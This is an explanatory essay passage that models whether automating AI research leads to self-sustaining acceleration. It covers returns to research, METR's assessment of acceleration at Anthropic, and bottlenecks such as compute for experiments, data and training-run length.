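R is research effort and c is a constant. The exponent a measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is below one if researchers duplicate each other's work, so that doubling their number less than doubles their output. The exponent b measures how quickly improvements get harder to find. If b is 0, a fixed team improves efficiency by the same percentage every month. If b is 1, the team adds the same absolute amount every month, so each doubling takes twice as long as the one before.

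Suppose first that people do all the research and their number never changes. If b = 1 and the first doubling takes 4 months, the second takes 8, the third takes 16, and the first ten take 341 years in total. Actual progress has been far steadier because companies kept adding researchers and chips.

Now suppose that AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If better algorithms make models cheaper to run as well as to train, a doubling of E lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort then grows in step with efficiency, and putting E in place of R gives

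dE/dt = c·E^(1 + a − b).

This is the growth equation from the first section, with ε equal to 1 + a − b. Growth speeds up if a is greater than b, that is, if the return to research, a/b, is above one. Throughout the table, b is 1 and the first doubling takes 4 months.

| a | Each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | Ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 13% shorter | 1.1 months | 23 months |
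| 1.0 | the same | 4 months | 40 months |
| 0.8 | 15% longer | 14 months | 81 months |

Ten doublings make the algorithms 1,024 times as efficient. In the top row, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many would fit into 31 months if no limit intervened. In the bottom row, progress slows from the start, but the ten doublings still take far less than the 341 years a fixed human team would need.

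Once the first doubling time is fixed, only the difference between a and b affects the path. A process with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4 would follow the top row exactly. The result therefore doesn't depend on an a as high as 1.2, which may look odd because researchers usually get in one another's way.

### Full automation is neither sufficient nor necessary

All three rows describe fully automated research, so automation alone doesn't determine which row we are in. That depends partly on how quickly improvements get harder to find. In other fields, from agriculture to semiconductors, Cunningham and colleagues note that steady progress has required more and more research effort.

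Even in the bottom row, though, automation could have an enormous effect for a while. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, argues that a company that had just automated its research and development (R&D) could soon run orders of magnitude more AI researchers than there are leading human ones. Suppose the true increase in research effort is only tenfold and a is 0.8. The pace of progress jumps by a factor of 6.3, so the next doubling takes 19 days instead of 4 months. Each later doubling takes 15% longer than the last, and the pace returns to its pre-automation level after about 23 months, when efficiency has risen 10,000-fold. So a loop that slows from its first day could produce ten times the gain that the accelerating loop in the table produces in the same period.

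That calculation assumes that efficiency can rise 10,000-fold and that companies can train new models quickly enough to use each improvement. Training a leading model now takes months. Forethought considers this a real obstacle but expects better algorithms to shorten training runs too.

Partial automation can also be enough for acceleration. Suppose a 1% increase in AI labour raises total research effort by s%, with people and other inputs supplying the rest. The condition for acceleration is then s × a/b > 1, where a/b is the return to research. If the return is 2, s needs to be only a little over 0.5. If it is 1.2, s needs to be above about 0.83, and if it is 0.8, even full automation (s = 1) would fall short.

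These differences explain why people talk past each other about "recursive self-improvement". Tom Cunningham and Parker Whitfill survey definitions of the term in a note for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Some people use it for any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for AI systems that improve themselves without human help.

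Weak recursion, in which AI helps build new AI, is already here, since programmers at AI companies use AI to write the code that trains new models. Strong recursion requires the return to research, multiplied by AI's weight in the research, to exceed one. This condition is separate from autonomy, since strong recursion could begin with people still in charge of every project, and a company could remove every person from its research and still have only weak recursion.

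### Measuring the return to research

Researchers can estimate the return, a/b, without measuring a and b separately. Efficiency grows at the rate c·R^a·E^(−b), which stays constant only if R^a grows as fast as E^b. So when progress is steady, a/b equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Forethought bases its estimate on this ratio.

Eth and Davidson drew on studies from several fields to estimate how quickly AI software becomes more efficient. Image recognition algorithms needed half as much computing every 15 or 16 months. Translation programs improved faster, with efficiency doubling times of 4 and 6 months, and one analysis of the video game Dota found a doubling time of 25 days. For language models, Epoch AI estimated that training efficiency doubled about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.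 An informal analysis of the cost of running language models found a doubling time of 3.6 months, but some of the drop in cost came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson chose a figure in between, about 6 months, for both training and running.

They measured research effort by the number of human researchers in the field and concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than that number. If so, the return would be above one, and fully automated research would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips.

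If efficiency doubles every 6 months, it quadruples each year, so the return is above one as long as research effort grows less than fourfold a year. According to figures that Cunningham and colleagues collect, staff numbers at leading AI companies have grown two- to threefold a year. The several estimates of efficiency growth they collect give very different returns.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What it covers | Return if effort doubles yearly | Return if effort triples yearly |
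|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | initial training of small models | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 2.5 times | initial training of the largest models | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| 3 times | initial training | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | all stages of development | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 4 times | Forethought's estimate | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 times | all stages of development | 3.3 | 2.1 |

Most of the table supports Eth and Davidson, but the values below one are plausible too. The estimates of 1.5 and 2.5 times come from work that compared algorithms at different scales and found that many improvements help mainly in large models. If so, some of the apparent progress in algorithms actually comes from having more chips, and automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would not get that benefit.

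Headcount also leaves out the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which has grown even faster than staff numbers. But efficiency figures leave out abilities that no earlier model had. Forethought thinks these abilities may have mattered more than efficiency, in which case the true return is higher than the table suggests.

### Three factors that must multiply to more than one

The simple loop assumes that better algorithms give a company more AI researchers of the same quality. In practice they also give it cleverer ones. Cunningham and colleagues allow for this by splitting the loop into three steps, each with its own elasticity. Strong recursion requires that

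return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1.

To quantify the three factors, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on this index than its predecessor, Opus 4.7.

They set the return to research at 1 because, in the estimates they chose, efficiency and research effort both triple every year. The last factor is 6.5. Across many models, multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and they assume that multiplying efficiency by 2.7 would add the same amount. Doubling efficiency therefore adds about 4.5 points, and gaining one point requires about 15% more efficiency (in logarithmic terms).

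With a return of 1, it takes 15% more research effort to get 15% more efficiency. So the loop sustains itself if each extra point on the index lets a company do at least 15% more research. Anthropic would meet this condition if moving from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made it 15% more productive at research.

Nobody has measured the middle factor well. To estimate it roughly, Cunningham and colleagues start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for software engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. Between the two releases, Anthropic's engineers said in a company survey that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, well below 15%. With that value, the three factors multiply to 0.56.

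Two of the researchers call this calibration "very loose" in the note for METR, and they are right. Its most obvious weakness is the return of 1. If the return were 1.8, which is inside the range in the table above, the same 9% would be enough.

The fourfold figure is doubtful as well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers it very unlikely if taken literally. It would mean that Anthropic would be just as happy to give up AI altogether if its technical staff could each do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. The division also mixes two models, because the survey concerned Claude Mythos Preview and the 16 points belong to Opus 4.8.

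Even an accurate figure for staff productivity would overstate the gain in research effort, because research also needs computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing models. If labour has a weight of one third, making researchers four times as productive raises research effort by about 59%.

They suggest a second way to estimate the middle factor, which also gives a low answer. They model AI labour as the number of AI researchers multiplied by a quality term, and older studies imply that quality rises by 15% to 30% for each point on the index. The middle factor is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers. At 30%, that share would have to be more than half to reach the threshold, and at 15% no share would be large enough.

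Nobody outside the AI companies knows what share of their research computing goes to running coding models internally, but it is rising fast. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that its share had grown 100-fold in six months, which means it was at most 1% at the start.

An average over 16 points may also hide a steep rise towards the end. Cunningham and colleagues expect the middle factor to increase, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Acceleration depends on the gain from the next point, which their calculation can't show.

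### What the companies measure

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research is done by AI. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where it works fully autonomously. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a brief instruction, under human oversight. By August, 26% of the work was at AL4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% involved AI at least as a collaborator, and no area Anthropic measured had reached full autonomy. About 30,000 AI agents were working at once on the company's most used internal platform.

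Going from 1% to 26% in six months is remarkable, but the index measures the share of work that AI leads, not how much faster research goes. If the work that AI leads took no time and everything else went at its old speed, research would take 74% as long as before, making it only 1.35 times as fast. The real effect could be larger, because AI also helps with the other 74%, or smaller, because AI may have taken over the tasks that mattered least. Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI systems to evaluate AI's work.

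Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they did between 2021 and 2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, estimated that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output under every standard economic model he tried. The estimated gain in research is smaller than the gain in code because coding is only part of research. His estimate assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be. Other METR staff disagree with his assumptions, and this one seems especially weak because AI systems can produce long-winded code at almost no cost.

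Research judgement is harder to automate and harder to measure. Anthropic compared the decisions its models and researchers made in AI research projects. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made better decisions than the researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the 2025 models. Cunningham and colleagues point out that companies also report that their models beat people given 8 to 40 hours on optimisation problems, but do poorly at complex debugging.

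People's reports of their own productivity are the weakest evidence. In one well-known trial from early 2025, AI slowed experienced programmers down. Anthropic's staff now report gains too large to take literally. In informal Slack polls, people using the company's best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That was double what staff had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

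If people exaggerated by the same factor both times, the doubling may be more informative than the level. With the usual caveats, the doubling would put the loop over the 15% threshold if the newer model were less than 4.5 points better than Mythos 5. If labour has a weight of only one third, the gap would have to be less than 1.5 points.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

All these measures concern inputs to research. The strongest evidence on output is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. It addressed whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any speed-up was due to AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it.

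METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, histories of algorithmic efficiency, computing use, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. Anthropic refused a small number of requests. METR takes no payment for such work, although AI companies give it access to their models and free usage.

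METR's central finding is that benchmark scores on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Considering all the evidence, most of the METR staff on the project believed that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. They had previously thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the dependence on more computing power. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

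Anthropic estimated the speed-up at 1.7 in its documentation for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, and newer unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9. People who track only public releases may therefore miss the latest part of the speed-up.

METR was confident that faster growth in training computing was not the cause. Suppose Anthropic's training computing had been growing 4.5-fold a year and its training efficiency threefold, both close to industry averages. If computing kept growing at the same rate while total progress became 1.9 times as fast, algorithms and data would have had to improve about three times as fast as before.

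Some of those improvements may have had causes other than AI, such as Anthropic's hiring, and METR thought that such causes probably played a large part in late 2025. By October 2026, METR attributed most of the speed-up to AI. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's estimate as about 80%, with high uncertainty. If AI caused 80% of an increase from 1 to 1.9 times the former pace, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its former level. Staff told METR that this came mostly from AI assisting people. AI systems could not yet make major contributions on their own to the most important parts of training, though there were early signs of such contributions.

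Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the published version, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the decision in a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing exactly what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and might help other developers go faster. That worry is reasonable, but removing the evidence means that the 80% figure depends on METR's judgement of evidence that METR describes as open to several interpretations.

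METR gave reasons it might be wrong in either direction. The benchmark index favours tasks whose results are easy to check, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like acceleration. On the other hand, some growth rates had risen again very recently, and the index has sometimes understated how much more useful models had become.

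Anthropic's own statements have since moved in the same direction. Its safety policy includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets this threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute the speedup to AI. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded from reading the public version that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

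Four days later, on 10 November, Anthropic amended the prospectus for its share offering to state that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. In documentation dated 9 November, it had judged that its newest release, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, but called that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction.

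Company disclosures have needed correcting before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that the risk of catastrophe from automated R&D was very low and found it inadequately supported. In November, METR judged that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration under way, ETV Bharat reports. McCandlish has promised that Anthropic will do its own analysis.

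### Why a doubled pace could still level off

Anthropic's progress could double in speed without strong recursion. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but the company's training compute, staff and supply of chips for experiments were all still growing. Self-sustaining acceleration would have to continue with all three held fixed, and no leading company has tried that.

A loop that is too weak to sustain itself can still multiply the growth that comes from outside. Let G be the product of the three factors in the condition above, r the return to research, and x the growth in research effort that comes from extra people and chips. When progress is steady, efficiency grows at a rate g that has two parts, one from outside and one from feedback:

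g = r·x + G·g, so g = r·x/(1 − G).

With G at one half, feedback doubles the pace of progress, and the pace stays at that level as long as the outside inputs keep growing as before. If they stopped growing, progress would slow, and with b = 1 its pace would halve each time efficiency quadrupled. The same multiplier applies to capability scores when training compute also grows at a steady rate.

By this calculation, Cunningham and colleagues' rough product of 0.56 would eventually make progress 2.3 times as fast, close to the doubled pace METR found. The agreement may be luck, since both numbers are so uncertain. Still, it shows that the economists' doubts about self-sustaining acceleration are consistent with METR's finding.

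However, the pace takes time to settle, and a measurement taken before then is harder to interpret. The next table shows the pace of capability progress one year after feedback switches on all at once, as a multiple of the earlier pace. It assumes that outside research effort and efficiency had each been tripling every year and that training compute had been growing 4.5-fold a year.

| G | After one year, a = b = 1 | After one year, a = b = 0.5 | Eventually |
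|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1.7 | 5 |
| 1.0 | 6.3 | 2.1 | no limit |

The return to research is 1 in both middle columns, but research effort takes longer to have its effect in the second. METR's figure of 1.9 corresponds to a G of about 0.6 in the first column, which is well within the weak range, and about 0.9 in the second. At 2.8, the top of METR's interval, G in the second column is above one. A doubled pace after one year is therefore consistent with both a loop that will level off at two or three times its old speed and one on the edge of strong recursion. Knowing the ratio of a to b is not enough to tell these apart.

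G may not stay constant either. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. METR saw no convincing sign of a bottleneck that would limit progress within twelve months, but it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the assessment and was not confident in the result. Such an extrapolation assumes that G keeps rising, and one year of data from one company is weak evidence that it will.

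The loop can still matter if G stays below one. At a G of 0.5, the eventual pace is twice the old one, and at 0.8 it is five times the old one. In the share equation, a gap in growth rates that large could lead to AI dominance as surely as strong recursion would, provided the outside inputs kept growing long enough.

It is also unclear which capabilities are growing faster. METR's conclusion covers well-specified tasks, and AI research contains many of them, such as making a training program run faster. Cunningham and colleagues show that the feedback loop needs only the capabilities useful for improving algorithms. Those could accelerate while the capabilities that businesses pay for, or that would let AI systems run institutions, improved at their old rate. AI would then become very good at making AI more efficient, but its share of the world's resources might hardly change. If progress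 in the narrow skills spilled over, for instance because AI researchers discovered how to make models learn a new job from a few examples, that share could change very quickly.

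## Diminishing returns and bottlenecks in AI research

A feedback loop in AI research can weaken in two ways. Under diminishing returns, each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the same effort achieves less. Under a bottleneck, some input that AI cannot supply, such as computing power for experiments, limits progress no matter how plentiful the other inputs become. Extra AI researchers can make up for diminishing returns if their number grows fast enough, but not for a strict bottleneck.

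### How much harder ideas get

The standard evidence on diminishing returns is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb compared research effort with results across several industries. Their best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years. They found that each doubling had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

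A team of fixed size would have slowed down badly. But the same figures imply a high return to research. Over about 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times, while research effort doubled a little more than four times. That is nearly five doublings of density for each doubling of effort, far above the threshold of one. If the researchers had been programs running on a fixed number of chips, and each doubling of density had doubled the number of programs, progress would have accelerated even as ideas became harder to find. (This ignores the years it takes to build a chip factory.)

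The return looks much lower for the whole economy, at about 0.4. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep income per person growing at a constant rate, and at 2% growth, income doubles only about every 35 years. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the loop would accelerate in the earlier case and fade in this one. The estimates for AI software in the previous section run from 0.4 to 3.3, which covers most of the range between the two returns.

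### Low-hanging fruit

Those figures treat research as a single stock of ideas that anyone can add to. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, assume instead that AI agents can find only some of the ideas. People can reach every apple on the tree, while agents pick faster but reach only a fraction λ of them. If people and agents find apples at rates r_H and r_A, and a company spends x_H on people and x_A on agents, then

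apples remaining = λ·e^(−r_H·x_H − r_A·x_A) + (1 − λ)·e^(−r_H·x_H).

The first term represents the low apples, which both agents and people can pick, and the second represents the high apples, which only people can pick. Suppose agents can reach 60% of the apples and pick them ten times as fast as people do for the same money (r_A = 1, r_H = 0.1). The table shows the share of apples still on the tree.

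| Units spent | Agents only | People only | Best mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 90% | 62% |
| 5 | 40% | 61% | 35% |
| 10 | 40% | 37% | 21% |
| 20 | 40% | 14% | 8% |

Agents progress quickly at first and then stop, and people overtake them after about nine units of spending. The best plan spends the first 2.6 units on agents and the rest on people. A second run of the same agent adds almost nothing, so even if one agent is worth a week of a person's work, two may not be worth two weeks. Agents also raise the level of progress but not its later rate, because people still find the same percentage of the remaining apples per unit of spending.

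In early 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy let an AI agent work for about two days on the training program for a small language model. The agent tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut the time needed to train a model to GPT-2's level by about 11%. Karpathy had missed these improvements, but they were mostly adjustments to settings, and he did not regard them as groundbreaking research.

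A public contest to train a GPT-2-level model as fast as possible allows AI systems' contributions to be compared with people's. Since May 2024, 77 records have brought the training time down from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. One person's new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a model's weights during training) cut the time by 21%, and other developers then used it in far larger models. Two patches from AI systems cut the time by about 1.2% and 0.9%.

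METR later measured how much progress money bought in the same contest. Cunningham and colleagues report that agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept making improvements at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The comparison relies on a single agent run and on contributors' recollections of the time they spent.

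The apple-picking model predicts that each new generation of AI brings a jump in progress, not a lasting rise in its speed. Frequent jumps can still look like fast growth. If a new model arrived every six months and each could reach enough new ideas to raise efficiency by 30%, agents alone would add 69% a year. Cunningham and Shetty's condition for explosive growth is that each doubling in the length of task agents can handle, measured in human working time, must help them produce more than one further doubling in the next generation. Whether it does depends on how many ideas lie just beyond the agents' present reach.

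Nobody knows how many there are. The model also leaves out the help that AI gives to people, which METR says has accounted for most of AI's effect at Anthropic so far.

### Weak links

Suppose AI makes 90% of the work in a research project 100 times faster and leaves the other 10% unchanged. A project that took 100 days now takes 0.9 days for the automated part and 10 days for the rest, so it finishes about 9 times faster. Making the automated part infinitely fast would only raise the overall speedup to 10 times. Automating 99% of the work at the same hundredfold speed would raise it to about 50 times.

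Even the factor of 9 assumes that people who used to do the automated work can switch to the remaining work. If choosing promising research directions is the part AI can't do, and only a tenth of the staff know how to do it, the company finishes no more projects than before until it trains or hires more people who can.

Economists call the slow steps weak links because they limit the output of the whole process. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones apply this idea to AI by modeling production as many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. As machines make some tasks cheap, spending shifts to the tasks that still need people, and growth depends increasingly on what is essential and hard to improve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones uses the same reasoning to explain why even very capable AI might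 change the economy gradually.

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) argues that how much AI speeds up research depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. A company can therefore report very large gains on the tasks it has automated and still do research only twice as fast as before.

Bottlenecks in AI research can ease over time. If people must do a fraction h of the work, automating the rest can speed it up by a factor of at most 1/h. If that fraction falls from 10% to 5% and then to 2.5%, the limit rises from 10 to 20 and then to 40. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research. Better technology lets each chip do more research, which by itself soon runs into the limit. It also makes AI more capable, which shrinks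 the share of tasks that only people can do and so raises the limit. This feedback loop can continue if that share shrinks fast enough. The model leaves out shortages of computing power for training and experiments, which a larger supply of AI labour would not relieve.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes a lot of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 90% of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. If a company suddenly had a thousand times as many researchers but no more chips, most of the researchers might be waiting to run their experiments.

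How bad this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, and extra thinking can make up for a shortage of experiments. When it is below one, they are complements, and the scarcer input limits total research effort. The next table shows how much research effort rises as labour increases and computing stays fixed, assuming labour starts with a weight of one third.

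| σ | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.9 | 2.0 | 5.9 | 38 |
| 1 | 2.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 3.2 | 174 | no limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as computing became much cheaper relative to staff between 2014 and 2024. Here σ is the percentage by which companies raise computing per employee when the relative price of computing falls by 1%, and a value above 1 means the two are substitutes. The estimate was 2.58, which implies that a large AI workforce could make rapid progress on existing chips.

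They then replaced the raw amount of computing with the number of near-frontier experiments, which may be what matters because an experiment at close to full scale needs more computing as leading models grow. The price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. With this change, the estimate of σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

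The same 27 observations therefore support both the top and bottom rows of the table. If σ is above one, Whitfill and Wu's condition for explosive growth on fixed hardware is the familiar requirement that the return to research exceed one. If σ is below one, growth explodes only if improvements get easier to find as algorithms get better. They find this implausible because a fixed team of people could then set off an explosion unaided.

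Their data aren't enough to show which of the two is right. They had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was a third of training computing for every company in every year. If the true fraction was constant, using the wrong value would do no harm, but if it changed, both results could be distorted. Assuming a fixed fraction is especially damaging for the second result, because it amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments stayed constant.

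The first result also depends on how computing prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used a different calculation, σ fell from above one to 0.89. They describe this as qualitatively similar, but a σ below one means that computing would limit progress in the long run. That limit would still be much looser than with a σ near zero, since the table shows that a σ of 0.9 allows a 38-fold increase in research effort.

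Forethought notes that sceptics of an intelligence explosion often point to hardware as a bottleneck. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Forethought's Tom Davidson replies that economists' estimates of σ come from ordinary industries and modest changes, and may not apply when one input becomes thousands of times more abundant. He also expects AI researchers to get more from each experiment by designing it better or running it at a smaller scale.

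Better algorithms don't necessarily ease the bottleneck. Whitfill and Wu point out that they make the leading models better for the same amount of computing, so the experiments needed to improve those models still require as much computing relative to a full training run. Running smaller experiments does help. If researchers can predict the behaviour of a full-size model from one a thousandth of its size, they can run a thousand times as many useful tests on the same chips. People already extrapolate this way, so AI eases the bottleneck only if it learns to extrapolate from smaller models than people can.

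Whether cleverness can replace experiments depends on the problem. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, compares research to a search for low ground on a landscape that nobody can see. If the landscape is random, AI does not help, because the result of one test gives no information about where to look next. If it has structure, AI could help a great deal. For example, if one test in a hundred finds an improvement, an AI system that picked candidates with a one in ten chance of success would make the same chips ten times as productive. Machine learning does have structure, since experienced people choose better experiments than beginners, but this doesn't establish how much more structure AI could find.

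Recent history offers mild support for the feedback loop. According to growth rates collected by Cunningham and colleagues, the computing used in training has grown four- to fivefold a year, while the world's stock of AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold. If training computing grew 4.5-fold a year, the number of full-scale runs those chips could support fell by about a quarter each year, yet algorithms kept improving. If progress strictly depended on near-frontier experiments, it should have slowed. But the leading companies may have acquired chips faster than the world as a whole and so avoided this decline.

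### Gains that appear only at large scale

Fixed hardware could limit progress even if experiments were free. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed well-known improvements from a small model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more computing it then needed. All the improvements they tested made training 7.9 times as efficient, and adding published estimates for others still left the total below 100.

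They concluded that most of the missing gain exists only in large models. Its main source is the switch from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, which nearly all current language models use. In their experiments, the transformer's advantage grew with scale, from 7.9-fold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to 2023 computing budgets gives a 352-fold gain from the switch. A better rule for dividing computing between model size and the amount of training data multiplies the gain by another 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the 3,360-fold total gain that the researchers could reconstruct.

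That is a long extrapolation, since none of their models had more than 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model). The result is also sensitive to how they trained the LSTM, and it still leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained. Their sample stops in 2023, before companies began to train models extensively to reason at length. But a moderate error would not close the gap between less than 100 and several thousand.

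Gundlach and colleagues give an example of how buying more chips can look like progress in algorithms. The example is a series of ever-larger transformers, with one later refinement that halves the computing needed. Their efficiency grows by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but the gain over an ordinary transformer stays at a factor of two, because nobody has invented anything else.

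Cunningham and colleagues take the idea to its extreme with the formula

capability = min(efficiency, compute) × compute.

Suppose a company has 100 units of computing and an efficiency of 50, so its capability, the product of the two, is 5,000. Automated researchers double efficiency to 100, and capability doubles to 10,000. They double efficiency again to 200, but capability stays at 10,000 because the company lacks the computing to exploit the better algorithms. If it then doubles its computing to 200, capability rises to 40,000. In this case, a software-only explosion would stall, and every later delivery of chips would be unusually valuable because the company would have a large stock of unused ideas.

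Developers may have found algorithms that suit large models simply because they were building large models. With a fixed stock of chips, the industry would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Cunningham and colleagues think such methods might still make rapid self-improvement feasible. Nobody has tested how much progress they would allow, because leading companies have never had to look for them.

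### Data and the length of training runs

Models also depend on training data. Some of the improvement that researchers attribute to algorithms comes from better data, although Gundlach and colleagues note that most past web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in efficiency. Filtering out bad text is largely a one-time gain for a company. Practice problems are easier to keep producing, and AI can help write them.

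AI can generate its own training data most effectively where a computer can check the answers. Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* describes how this works in mathematics, where AI generates many problems, discards the solutions that fail a check and trains on the rest. Games and simulated workplaces allow billions of attempts. A computer can't check the best price for a new product or the right terms for a treaty in this way, and each real attempt may take months. A way to learn from far fewer examples would relieve the data shortage, and people who expect a fast intelligence explosion assume that automated researchers will soon discover one. According to Transformer, this will probably require new paradigms.

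Time is also a bottleneck. A full-scale training run takes about three months, and an idea that needs one can't contribute to the next generation until the run ends. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) defines the generation time as the time for one trip around the loop. He proves that, however large the improvement per trip, growth can't go to infinity in finite time unless the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero.

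The third row of the growth table in the first section has an elasticity of 1.5 and an initial growth rate of 10%. The formula gives a size of 400 in year 19 and infinity in year 20. If improvements take effect only once a year, the size in year 20 is 53. Growth is still faster than exponential, and the size passes 1,000 in year 24.

A fixed generation time therefore delays an explosion and stops growth from reaching infinity in finite time, but does not by itself return growth to an ordinary pace. Ord also shows that growth can stay faster than exponential forever without ever reaching infinity, for example when the rate of improvement is proportional to X·log X. He expects any period of accelerating growth to end when developers can no longer shorten the loop. They can shorten it somewhat by changing the software around a model, or training the model further, instead of starting a new run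 from scratch.

### Human judgement

Choosing what to work on and recognising when a result is worthless may be the hardest parts of research to automate. The evidence that Cunningham and colleagues collect is mixed. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2025) found that AI-generated ideas for AI research earned high ratings relative to human ones. In *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, Trehan and Chopra (2026) describe four attempts at autonomous research and report weaknesses in both choosing ideas and carrying them out.

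Four attempts are too few to establish a success rate, and a highly rated idea may still fail when tested. If agents could complete an entire project but produce work that experts reject, measures such as lines of code would overstate how close research is to full automation. Anthropic found that its model made better research decisions than its staff 64% of the time, which points towards automation. But this finding concerns individual decisions, and a whole project requires a long series of decisions that depend on one another.

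People can also remain necessary for reasons unrelated to skill. If a company requires a person to approve each large training run, approval takes the same time no matter how clever the agents become. That bottleneck would be deliberate, and the company could remove it under competitive pressure.

### Growth spurts

AI will probably improve some parts of its own development much sooner than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this can produce a growth spurt, a temporary acceleration that looks self-sustaining.

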